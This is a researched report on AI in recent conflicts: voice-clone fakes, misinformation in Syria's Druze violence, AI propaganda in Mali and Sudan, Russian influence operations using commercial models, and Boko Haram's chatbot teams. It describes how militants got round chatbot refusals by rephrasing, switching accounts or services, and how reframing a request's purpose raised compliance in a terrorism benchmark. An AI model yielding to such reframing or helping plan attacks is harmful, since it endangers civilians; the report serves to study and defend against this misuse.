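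Voice cloning adds most when the audience knows the speaker's voice. In November 2023 a clip circulated in which the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to say that Remembrance weekend events should give way to a pro-Palestinian march. Many Londoners know how Khan sounds, so a fake had to sound like him. In *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for ‘Remembrance weekend’*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, at first concluded only that there was no evidence the clip was genuine, even though Khan is famous and his office had issued a denial. Full Fact later judged the clip likely to be a deepfake.

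Few people in Hama or Homs can have known what Marwan Kiwan sounded like, so a recording of any angry man with a suitable accent would have worked if it circulated under Kiwan's name. An AI clone of his voice would probably have added little in April 2025. In future, a clone could add much more to a false order attributed to al-Sharaa or a militia commander, whose followers would recognise the voice.

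### Why the denials did not stop the violence

A man in Mleiha could have believed both Kiwan and the ministry and stayed just as angry, because neither could rule out that another Druze had insulted the Prophet. Kiwan could deny only that he had done so himself, and the ministry was still looking for the speaker in the recording. The ministry also thanked the public for "sincere and rightful" reactions in defence of the Prophet's honour before asking people to keep the peace, The Media Line reported.

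Some attackers may not have cared whose voice was on the recording. A senior Druze source told Rudaw that the gunmen used it as a pretext. Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, a researcher who has known Kiwan for years, thinks it stirred up an old belief that the Druze are infidels and a newer suspicion that they side with Israel. In the Middle East Forum's *The Recent Violence Against Druze in Syria*, he writes that the gunmen probably also wanted revenge for an earlier incident in Jaramana, and that the suburb was exposed because it lies far from the main Druze territory. His article is an opinion piece for an advocacy organisation, but the Commission's witnesses also described attackers who called Druze families "pigs" while robbing them.

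Distrust was most damaging among the Druze. Weeks after the killings on the coast, few Druze expected the state to protect them. "It's as if there's no state or government in charge," a Jaramana resident told Sanadiki. Druze fighters defended their own towns, others drove up from Suwayda to help, and the battle spread along the road they took. No statement about the recording's origin could have made them feel safe enough to stay at home.

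The ministry that cleared Kiwan also employed the men who, according to the Commission, let the gunmen through the checkpoint. Etana Syria, a research organisation cited by the EUAA, reported that the Sunni factions had "tacit support" from the government. But the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank also cited by the EUAA, judged that government efforts had helped to restrain retaliatory killings, and reported that some Druze fighters had joined government forces against Sunni extremists. The Commission could not determine which forces carried out the murders in Jaramana and Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, but concluded that government forces may have violated the right to life by failing to stop the other gunmen.

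Video denials may also become less convincing as AI video improves. In March 2026, after rumours of his death spread online, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had to show that he was alive and that footage of him was not AI-made, according to Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

### The Southport riots

A similar sequence of events took place in England nine months before Jaramana. On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north-west. Social media posts gave a false name for him and described him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Police said he was born in Cardiff and, the next day, that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd still attacked police officers and the town's mosque. Rioting spread to other towns and cities over the following week, and some rioters tried to burn down hotels that housed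 asylum seekers.

The official denial failed in England too, but nobody died in the riots. Police made more than 1,800 arrests over the following year, and about 1,100 people faced charges. On 7 August, eight days after the mosque attack, a court sentenced a Southport rioter to three years in prison. Two days later, judges jailed two men who had not joined the riots but had posted messages urging people to attack hotels.

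Syria's government announced several arrests on 30 April 2025. The justice system did little more after the much larger killings that July. A national inquiry reported the arrest of 23 members of government forces, and some of the accused reportedly went free under a presidential amnesty in February 2026.

The two cases differ in more than their courts. English rioters threw bricks, while the men who attacked Jaramana had mortars and machine guns, and Syria had just come out of 14 years of civil war. It is also hard to say what ended the English riots, because the first prison sentences came on the same day that thousands of people demonstrated against racism. Still, the comparison suggests that the police protected people in England. The correction reached the public too late or failed to persuade the rioters, but lines of officers kept them from killing anyone.

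### Online hate in the July violence

Ten weeks after the April clashes ended, fighting in Suwayda killed more than 1,700 people, most of them Druze. New Lines Magazine has traced growing tension between Druze and Bedouin villagers there to the April violence and the recording. The Commission identifies the trigger as the abduction of a Druze merchant on 11 July, which led to retaliatory kidnappings. It lists the April clashes only as background, alongside the killings on the coast, disputes over land and water, the spread of weapons and failed talks about how much autonomy Suwayda should keep.

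Government forces entered the province on 14 July with tribal fighters, and many of them murdered and robbed Druze civilians. After they withdrew on 16 July, Druze armed groups attacked Bedouin civilians and drove nearly all of them out of the areas they controlled. Thousands of tribal fighters from across Syria then arrived and burned almost every home in 35 villages.

The Commission found that misinformation helped bring those tribal fighters to Suwayda. Reports of attacks on Bedouins spread quickly on social media, and many of the attacks were real, but others were invented. One widely shared video supposedly showed Druze fighters throwing people off buildings, but the Islamic State group had filmed it in Mosul, Iraq, in 2015. Another presented a headless child's body as proof that Druze fighters were beheading children, but investigators concluded that a projectile had caused the injury.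 Some channels called directly for violence against the Druze.

False claims also circulated on the other side, including one about a massacre at Suwayda's national hospital. The Commission found no evidence of a mass killing there. It confirmed one killing inside the hospital and a second case, in which witnesses last saw a man alive under interrogation there and his body turned up outside shortly afterwards. People it interviewed from both communities repeated stories of murdered newborns that it could not substantiate. The Commission's examples of false claims involve old footage, real footage with false captions and invented stories, and it does not attribute any of them to AI. The kidnapping video in Dhule similarly used photographs from Ghouta to support a false claim.

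Telephone and internet connections in Suwayda failed between 15 and 21 July, so residents could not contradict false reports or pass on true ones. Meanwhile, fighters filmed their own abuses and posted the videos. Anyone trying to calm people down would have had to deal with genuine videos of atrocities as well as fake ones.

The role of closed messaging is clearest in the Commission's findings on universities. From April onwards, students in Damascus, Aleppo, Homs and Dar'a used WhatsApp groups and other platforms to incite discrimination and violence against Druze classmates. Threats and some physical attacks followed, and many Druze students dropped out. The education authorities had already banned content that incited sectarian hatred, but students told the Commission that neither university administrators nor government officials had taken concrete steps to protect them. The Commission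 recommended that universities monitor incitement and discipline those responsible, and that the government work with religious and community leaders on early warning.

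## Mali, 2025 to 2026: AI propaganda on every side of a war

*Algorithms at War*, a study published on 9 September 2026 by the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, found that every party to Mali's war, or its supporters, now uses generative AI for propaganda. Researchers have found AI-made posters, videos and even an invented soldier, but nobody has tied any of them to a particular killing. In Syria, by contrast, gunmen acted on a recording that may have involved no AI.

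### The war and its audience

Mali has been at war since a rebellion began in the north in 2012. Its military government has cut ties with the West and relies on Africa Corps, the Russian successor to the Wagner mercenary group. The government is fighting JNIM, a jihadist coalition affiliated with al-Qaeda, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg movement that wants independence for the north. JNIM and the FLA became allies in 2025, and on 25 April 2026 they attacked several towns at once, killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, and drove Malian and Russian troops out of the northern town of Kidal. It was the largest attack by an armed group since 2012, according to Africanews' *Al-Qaeda-linked armed group JNIM releases propaganda video of Mali attack* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) reports that since July the army and Africa Corps have killed and wounded scores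 of civilians, and that insurgents have tortured and executed captured soldiers.

Only a minority of Malians can see the online propaganda directly. Internet use rose from 2.8% of the population in 2012 to 35% by early 2024, according to figures in de Bruijn's *Digital Communication as a Weapon* (2025), and almost a fifth of adults regularly used social media a year later. Local journalists often can't correct what these people see. In a survey that Schroeder and colleagues cite, about 68% of Malian journalists and media workers said they worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security and justice.

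### JNIM's posters and an invented fighter

JNIM uses AI the least. In June 2026 its media arm, Az-Zallaqa, released AI-generated posters of fighters in combat to announce real videos of the April attacks. Anyone with basic design software could have made the posters, and the footage was probably far better propaganda. allAfrica's *Le Timbuktu Institute analyse l'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans la guerre informationnelle* (2026) quotes the institute's judgement that the group is still in a phase of limited experimentation.

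FLA supporters have been more inventive. Their best-known creation is Azzghim, a fictional Tuareg fighter who denounces Africa Corps in fiery TikTok videos. The Senegalese newspaper Sud Quotidien reported that one account, @tawri.n.azawad, has 207,000 followers and only reposts and remixes his videos. Another account, @asnan831, features a teenage boy whose still images also show signs of AI. The accounts repost one another, which can make support for independence look broader than it is. Members and sympathisers run them unofficially, so they are poor evidence of what the FLA's commanders want.

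The army cannot capture or interrogate a fighter invented with AI, and his makers can choose whatever age and biography suits the audience. A teenage character may reach teenagers more easily than a bearded commander would. This is a real advantage, because a movement without AI needs a volunteer who is willing to show his face, but it is limited because a masked volunteer could deliver most of the same speeches.

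### Russia as sponsor

Africa Corps can draw on the money and expertise of the Russian state, and its use of AI is the most sophisticated in the study. Russian disinformation in the region predates these AI tools. Bakary Sambe, the institute's director, told the French broadcaster RFI that researchers had counted 19 Russian disinformation campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018. After the fighting in Kidal, Sambe said, deepfakes and coordinated posts portrayed Africa Corps favourably and disguised its defeat. Russian paramilitaries also used AI to spread the claim that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers.

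Others had already documented parts of this effort. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta identified a Russian operation that used OpenAI's models to produce comments, articles and images in English and French for audiences in sub-Saharan Africa. Officials from France, Britain and the European Union exposed a network of fake news sites filled with AI-generated content and named African Initiative, the media arm of Africa Corps, as its operator.

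The most detailed account of such an operation comes from the Central African Republic, where Russian forces also support the government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, whom the company linked to the influence branch of Africa Corps. The operator chose the topics and talking points, and Anthropic's model, Claude, turned them into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that seemed to listeners to be an ordinary local one. The operator also used Claude to draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score employees' articles before deciding whom to dismiss.

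Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to stories based on anonymous sources. Given the killing of Meareg Amare in Bahir Dar, the refusal looks like the most valuable safeguard in the case, although the operator may have found another way to publish the names. Anthropic discovered the operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian mercenaries.

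Companies have less control over a government that runs AI on its own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned every account it had tied to state surveillance operations, and that Mali's government then ran its surveillance platform locally on other models. A propaganda office could also run models locally. In experiments reviewed by Schroeder and colleagues, small open-weight models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voice of an invented person, though nobody has tested them in a real campaign.

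### Accounts that favour the government

The largest audience figures in the study are for pro-government content. The TikTok account @6tm_officiel has more than 436,000 followers and posts AI-generated videos that celebrate the army and Africa Corps. One video, which shows the recapture of Kidal after the April attacks, reached 4.7 million views. An individual in Bamako, the capital, runs the account, and it is unclear whether the government pays for it.

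The institute nevertheless describes the use of AI by the Malian authorities and Africa Corps as professional and systematic. It argues that the content diverts attention from worsening security. Few domestic outlets can contradict this content, because Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all tightened control over national media and cut off foreign broadcasters they find troublesome.

The view count probably overstates how many adults in Mali watched. Mali has roughly 12 million adults, so about 2.4 million of them regularly used social media in early 2025, half the number of views. Unless that figure has since doubled, many of the views came from repeat viewers, teenagers or people outside Mali. Some viewers will also not have believed what they saw.

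### How the researchers recognised AI

The published evidence consists mainly of visible and audible flaws. In JNIM's posters, buildings merged with vegetation, background details were blotchy and the images looked unnaturally smooth. In several of Azzghim's videos, the researchers found pixel anomalies, strange colouring, unnatural body movements and inconsistent sound.

The case against Azzghim is persuasive because it rests on several kinds of flaw across several videos. A single smooth-looking image is weaker evidence, because compression and beauty filters can have a similar effect. The method also finds only fakes with noticeable flaws, so the study probably understates the amount of AI material. Researchers who rely on signs such as smudged backgrounds will miss more fakes as image and video models improve. The study's figures describe individual accounts and videos, and do not measure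 what share of all Malian war propaganda is AI-made.

### What the researchers expect

The most alarming uses in the study have not been seen in Mali. The researchers think JNIM could translate its messages into some fifteen regional languages, including Bambara, Fulfulde, Hausa, Zarma and Tamasheq, and dub its videos for people who cannot read. Sambe imagines one message about pastoral pride for young Fulani and another about dignity for poor young people in the cities. Chatbots might adapt the appeal to each recruit. The institute points out that the Islamic State group already uses AI for translation, video production and recruitment chatbots. It also discusses drones and other military uses, mostly as future possibilities. The Nigerian insurgents' use of chatbots is better evidence on that subject.

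Dubbing might add less than the forecast suggests. Most members of Kaatiba Macina, the JNIM group that controls much of the countryside in central Mali, are local, so the group can already record sermons in the local language. WhatsApp voice messages can carry these recordings to people who cannot read. Dubbing would help more in places where JNIM has few members, such as a region it wants to enter, but there it would also have few people to catch the mistakes that language models still make in low-resource languages.

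In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested chatbots on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring an argument to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive. That experiment was about political opinions, though, and a recruiter may gain more from knowing that a young man has just lost his cattle.

### A ladder from assistant to swarm

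Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities or roles, share information, adjust to how people react and pursue a common goal with some independence. A large volume of AI-made posts does not meet this definition, and neither does a set of fake accounts that repeat centrally written messages on a schedule.

They sort influence campaigns into four levels by how much of the work people still do. This table applies their definitions to the Timbuktu Institute's observations in Mali.

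| Level | What AI does | What people do | Examples from Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | Creates, translates or varies messages | Choose the content and publish it | JNIM's posters, @6tm_officiel |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Gives several accounts different invented identities with aligned messages | Direct the accounts | Africa Corps' fake accounts, and possibly the Azzghim network |
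| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Agents read reactions, change messages or targets and coordinate across accounts | Supervise, with less involvement | None reported |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and reassign tasks | Set the overall aim | None reported |

The Azzghim network is a borderline case of level two because most of its accounts reuse one character, which makes them more like a fan club than a crowd of separate personas. A Russian network called Rybar is a clearer example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how Rybar's operators used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if they came from different parts of the world.

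Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they treat the fourth level as speculative.

Two operations that Anthropic disrupted show where the boundary now lies. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that had Claude invent news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. The process needed very little human work but did not respond to the audience, so it was an automated version of level one.

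The other operation was more adaptive. People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. It kept instruction files between sessions, so nobody had to direct each one. A committee still approved content, which places the operation somewhere between levels two and three. Part of the operation took place in private conversations, where outsiders could not have noticed it.

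### Volume and persuasion

AI helps propagandists produce more, though the extra articles matter only if people read them. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a state-backed outlet that posed as an American news site while spreading pro-Russian stories. It used AI to raise its output and showed no measured loss of credibility.

Anthropic reports that most of the material it found drew little or no genuine engagement. One French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, 318 of them about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and attracted few observable reactions. OpenAI described an elaborate Russian campaign, which included copied academic papers and an index favourable to Russia, that also seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an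 audience, which partly explains the low figures. In Anthropic's cases, content spread furthest when state media broadcast it on radio or television. @6tm_officiel, with hundreds of thousands of followers, is an exception among AI-made accounts.

Experiments show that AI can change minds once it has someone's attention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that chatbots shifted people's political opinions, and that a conversation did so more than a written message. They also found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Most Malian AI propaganda consists of short videos, which lack the persuasive advantage of conversation.

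These results may not hold in wartime Mali, and it is hard to know whether the effects would be larger or smaller there. Participants in a British or American survey have plenty of other news and little at stake. A Malian who rarely hears a foreign broadcaster may have no other report to check a victory video against. But many Malians have relatives in the war zones who phone or message with news of food shortages, militias and deaths, which may weaken the effect of a glossy video. Experiments also usually measure opinions soon after the message, while the important outcomes in Mali are whether a young man joins an armed group or a village accepts a reprisal against its neighbours.

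The closest evidence from Mali is mixed. De Bruijn judges that DIRPA, the army's communications department, has convinced most people on TikTok and X of the army's strength, with videos such as women dancing in military dress. But she found that people voice doubts in WhatsApp groups, where they feel safer. Public praise may therefore overstate how much people believe in the army's strength, particularly because criticizing the army is risky. Her research combined fieldwork with social media analysis and did not isolate the effect of AI.

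Diallo (2026), in *Mali. L'influence prospère d'abord sur les humiliations*, puts more weight on the war itself, arguing that influence campaigns in Mali succeed largely because they build on a series of defeats and collective frustrations. In early 2012, unverified images said to show soldiers killed at Aguelhoc spread by phone and on Facebook, years before generative AI could have made them. If Diallo is right, the Kidal video owed much of its audience to the defeat before it, and better graphics would have made little difference.

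### Cloned voices in Sudan

Propagandists in Sudan have made more use of cloned voices. The civil war there began in April 2023 between the army, under Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (Hemedti). Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026) describes how a TikTok channel linked to the RSF released supposedly leaked recordings in October 2023, in which an AI imitation of Omar al-Bashir, the former president, criticised al-Burhan. In March 2024 another fake recording, in which al-Burhan seemed to order the mass killing of civilians, received more than 230,000 views, and several politicians shared it.

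Al-Bashir ruled for 30 years, so many listeners knew his voice, unlike Marwan Kiwan's in Syria. Small Wars Journal reports that some of al-Bashir's supporters stopped backing the army because of the clips. That would be a rare case of AI propaganda with a known political effect, but the article gives no measurement of the shift, and people had many other reasons to change sides.

The army's supporters also used AI. After the RSF captured the city of el-Fasher in October 2025 and killed vast numbers of civilians there, AI-made videos of terrified families and begging children went viral, and one reached nearly 40 million views on TikTok. The atrocities were real, so these fakes could help the RSF dismiss genuine footage. The army had already tried a similar tactic when it claimed that Hemedti was dead and that all his recordings were AI-generated.

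Fewer than 29% of Sudanese people had internet access at the start of 2024. According to Small Wars Journal, both sides design their material to spread by word of mouth, which the collapse of independent journalism makes easier. Anthropic linked one operation in the war, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and posed as a Sudanese human rights group to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. It targeted diplomats and officials abroad as well as people caught up in the fighting.

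### From TikTok into WhatsApp groups

Most of the AI material the Timbuktu Institute identified was on TikTok, perhaps partly because researchers could watch it and count the views there. TikTok has been prominent in Mali since August 2023, especially among young people, but de Bruijn found that WhatsApp was the most actively used platform for mass messaging across the war zones. One man in Bamako told her he belonged to more than forty groups, most of them made up of members of his own community.

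According to de Bruijn, posts from X and Facebook often end up in WhatsApp groups. JNIM's official material starts on Telegram channels reserved for the group's messages and then moves to WhatsApp. The June posters and Azzghim could have taken the same route, but de Bruijn's research came before the posters and did not measure AI-made items. AI propaganda probably reaches Malian WhatsApp groups, though this is undocumented.

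Members of those groups exchange news of the fighting and of relatives, along with stories of past injustice, and in some groups they justify revenge attacks by militias from their own community. De Bruijn also found that people outside the war zones send money that militia members use to buy weapons. However, she considers a direct causal link between online messages and physical violence unproven.

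A TikTok user who suspects that Azzghim is fake can look at his other videos and read the comments, but someone who receives one saved video from an uncle in a family group chat has only the video and the uncle's word to judge by.

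## Nigeria, 2023 to 2026: how Boko Haram's factions used AI chatbots

Insurgents in north-eastern Nigeria asked commercial chatbots for advice on how to fight. This use of AI is harder to study than the propaganda in Mali, which was made to be seen. In *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study published on 10 July 2026 whose title quotes a former commander, Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher on technology and terrorism, concludes that both factions of Boko Haram had made chatbots a routine part of their operations. She did not measure how much more dangerous this made them.

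Boko Haram is the usual name for a jihadist insurgency that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and a group known as JAS, from the initials of its Arabic name. The army struggles to hold its positions against them. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) reports that ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025.

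The insurgents' camps are hard for the state to reach but have internet access. *Webification of Jihadism* (2023), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reported that ISWAP had acquired high-speed satellite internet. It also reported that, after the large public platforms restricted ISWAP, the group switched to WhatsApp for messages before, during and after attacks.

### Who Juelich interviewed

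Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that people needed a lot of persuading to talk, although she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade.

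Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, and Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, writes that they took place "over the past year". Some reporters have probably confused the dates of the interviews with the dates of the events. Juelich gave an interview for the AFP report carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which states that the testimony covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one militant could describe its use in 2025. If that is right, the interviews took place in 2025, and perhaps into 2026.

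The period of use matters more than the interview dates because it determines which chatbots the evidence covers. Almost all of the evidence concerns models that were at least 18 months old when the study appeared.

Other researchers had seen much less. In June 2025, GNET (2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and not very sophisticated, and cited an article reporting that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. By Juelich's account, ISWAP already had trained teams at that point. The two assessments differ largely because the researchers looked in different places. According to France 24, experts had until then inferred what jihadists did with AI from traces in forums and Telegram groups. Propaganda appears there, but only the company that runs a chatbot has a record of the questions typed into it.

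### Trainers, teams and subscriptions

Former ISWAP members said foreign Islamic State operatives visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach the group to use AI. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander told Juelich that "the white guys", as members called the trainers, coached a room of fighters around a big screen, where he first saw OpenAI's logo. The trainers brought laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They set up accounts, explained how to phrase questions and stayed in touch afterwards to help. JAS also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

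ASIS International reports that both factions then created AI teams of five to 20 people. The teams worked behind the front line, where they asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

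Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves. They passed questions to a commander or a team member, who consulted a chatbot and sent back the answer. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders limited access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight. Under this arrangement, a faction that loses one operator still has the accounts, the equipment and several colleagues who know the routine.

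Juelich argues that knowledge about AI now spreads between jihadist groups through the channels they have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. She infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation runs its provinces as a connected network, but her interviewees came only from Boko Haram.

Sharing is less formal elsewhere. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, found Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremist groups on Telegram exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

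### What the teams asked

Former members described using chatbots before, during and after operations. Commanders asked about tactics, including how to deploy fighters. Others wanted help with logistics, keeping communications and movements secret, or identifying and maintaining weapons seized from the army. Some asked about explosives, and a former JAS commander said AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. After an attack, teams described what had gone wrong and asked what to change.

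One former fighter said the faction had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60. He said it learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

In the best-documented example, the army had dug trenches around its bases, which stopped ISWAP's motorcycle attacks. Members had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, so they asked a chatbot how to do the same. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former member told Juelich that the group could cross the trenches the next time it attacked.

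The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms linked to AI, has tentatively matched this account to an assault on the town of Kukawa in November 2024, when fighters on motorcycles crossed defensive trenches. If the match is right, the jump worked but the attack still failed, judging by the news report from the time that the database cites, in which the state governor praised the army for a decisive victory.

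"Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," another former fighter told Juelich. The motorcycle story supports only part of that claim. The chatbot may have saved the fighters some time working out how to attempt the jump, but 18 of them still died through trial and error. A stunt rider might also ask how to jump a motorcycle, and Juelich told AFP that such requests are not necessarily sinister. A company would have had no reason to refuse the request unless it knew who was asking.

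Chatbots refused some questions about explosives. Former members said that trained users generally found ways round a refusal, and that when they couldn't, they switched to another account or another company's chatbot.

### How much difference the chatbots made

Juelich's evidence is what former members remember and believe, and most of it concerns improvements to things the factions could already do. HSToday reports that she does not claim AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

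People who have left an armed group may exaggerate its sophistication or repeat what leaders told them. The 27 interviewees also included many of the people most likely to have encountered the technology. Nobody has published the chat records, which would show what the factions asked and what answers they got, though the companies may still hold them. The testimony is more credible because members of two rival factions with different trainers gave similar accounts, and because a man inventing a success story would be unlikely to include 18 pointless deaths.

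The chatbots' contribution is harder to separate from that of the foreign trainers, laptops and secure connections the factions received in the same few years. Commanders did not need a chatbot to learn the danger of large formations after losing 60 men out of 200, and an experienced Islamic State operative could have recommended smaller units. The idea of using motorcycles may also have come from elsewhere. Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* calls the motorcycle units in a raid on Buni Gari uncharacteristic of ISWAP, and notes that the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel had used them before. To measure what the chatbots added, a researcher would need to know how the same fighters, with the same trainers, would have done without a chatbot.

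ASIS International quotes a bolder-sounding passage from the study, which describes how AI can improve recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communications in parallel, and how the combination "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks, which no single improvement could have supported. The passage is compatible with the more modest summary because it compares several improvements with one, rather than a group that has AI with a group that lacks it.

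Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, sees AI as a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism, according to the university's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). He told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. OpenAI has similarly reported that the propagandists and scammers it caught had added AI to methods they already used.

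A chatbot that only improves a group's existing abilities can still do a lot of damage when the group is large. ISWAP was already overrunning army bases, so even slightly better planning could lead to many deaths. A lone attacker in Europe might gain far more from the same chatbot, relative to what he knew before, but the police might then stop him.

Many analysts are sceptical that armed groups will adopt AI quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups prefer these weapons because they are dependable, whereas a failed experiment can waste scarce money or get people killed. Testing something new also gives spies and informers more opportunities. Many groups are split into factions, and few of their members are trained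 engineers.

Boko Haram's experience partly fits this argument, since its leaders gave the tools to a few trusted people and the group used AI to refine familiar weapons. But the argument applies best to expensive systems that have to work on the day of an attack. A chatbot subscription costs little, and a commander can ignore a bad answer. The Islamic State also did much of the experimenting and shared the results, so each affiliate did not have to take the risk alone. Caution therefore seems to predict what groups will do with AI's advice better than it predicts whether they will ask for it.

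Some former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and she found openness to them among her interviewees. Neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine, and their use of AI remained conventional. The fear that AI will change this is a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that extremists who wanted to kill on a large scale have usually lacked the skill, and that AI could supply some of it. The Nigerian evidence shows that a group with this motive is asking chatbots technical questions, but not whether newer models would make such a group much more capable.

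### What a terrorism benchmark found

Juelich's evidence is about older chatbots, and the companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since then, ASIS International reports. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), published nine days before her study, gives some idea of how newer chatbots behave. It presents a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorists' activity online. The non-profit put questions drawn from real terrorist cases to 27 leading models and graded the answers.

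The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and roughly one in ten neither fully refused nor helped much.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the design of the pilot, reports nearly 2,500 graded responses. If these were split evenly, each model had about 92, which is enough for a general picture but leaves the exact ranking of similar models uncertain. Falcon3 and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral were among the worst.

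The average also includes two open models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but the overall result does not depend on them. Again assuming equal numbers of questions, the other 25 models would have refused about 61% of the time.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, which developers have trained them to recognise, but only about a third in some other weapons categories. Changing the stated purpose of a request without changing its technical content raised compliance from 17% to 42%. This is directly relevant to Boko Haram because its trainers taught people how to phrase questions.

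The benchmark probably understates what a trained team could get from chatbots. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the pilot covered 26 of about 150 types of misuse the organisation has listed. The factions' teams could rephrase questions, continue a conversation and compare answers from six services. They had little trouble with English, and refusals have sometimes been weaker in low-resource languages, as the tests of GPT-4 in Zulu showed.

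The benchmark may overstate the danger in another respect. It compares an answer with a web search, but Boko Haram's members can also consult comrades who have built bombs for years. They would already know much of what the graders counted as usable help. The same answer could matter more to somebody acting alone. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count does not show how many of those deaths would have happened without a chatbot.

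Researchers using a different method reached similar conclusions. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a March 2026 investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots helped plan attacks when researchers posed as teenagers. The companies may be right that their safeguards have improved since 2024, but refusals across the market were still far from reliable in mid-2026.

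Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company do little for society if others "don't really care about safety". Boko Haram's teams had accounts on several services and could take a question to whichever one answered it.

### Open-weight models

Former members named services that run on company servers, where the companies can log conversations, change the safeguards overnight and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls over a downloaded copy, which works offline and cannot be updated or recalled remotely.

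An open model's refusals are also easier to remove, because users can alter the model after release. Free public tools can do this, which is why the two altered models in the benchmark complied with nearly everything. Tech Against Terrorism found that unaltered open models were not consistently less safe than closed ones.

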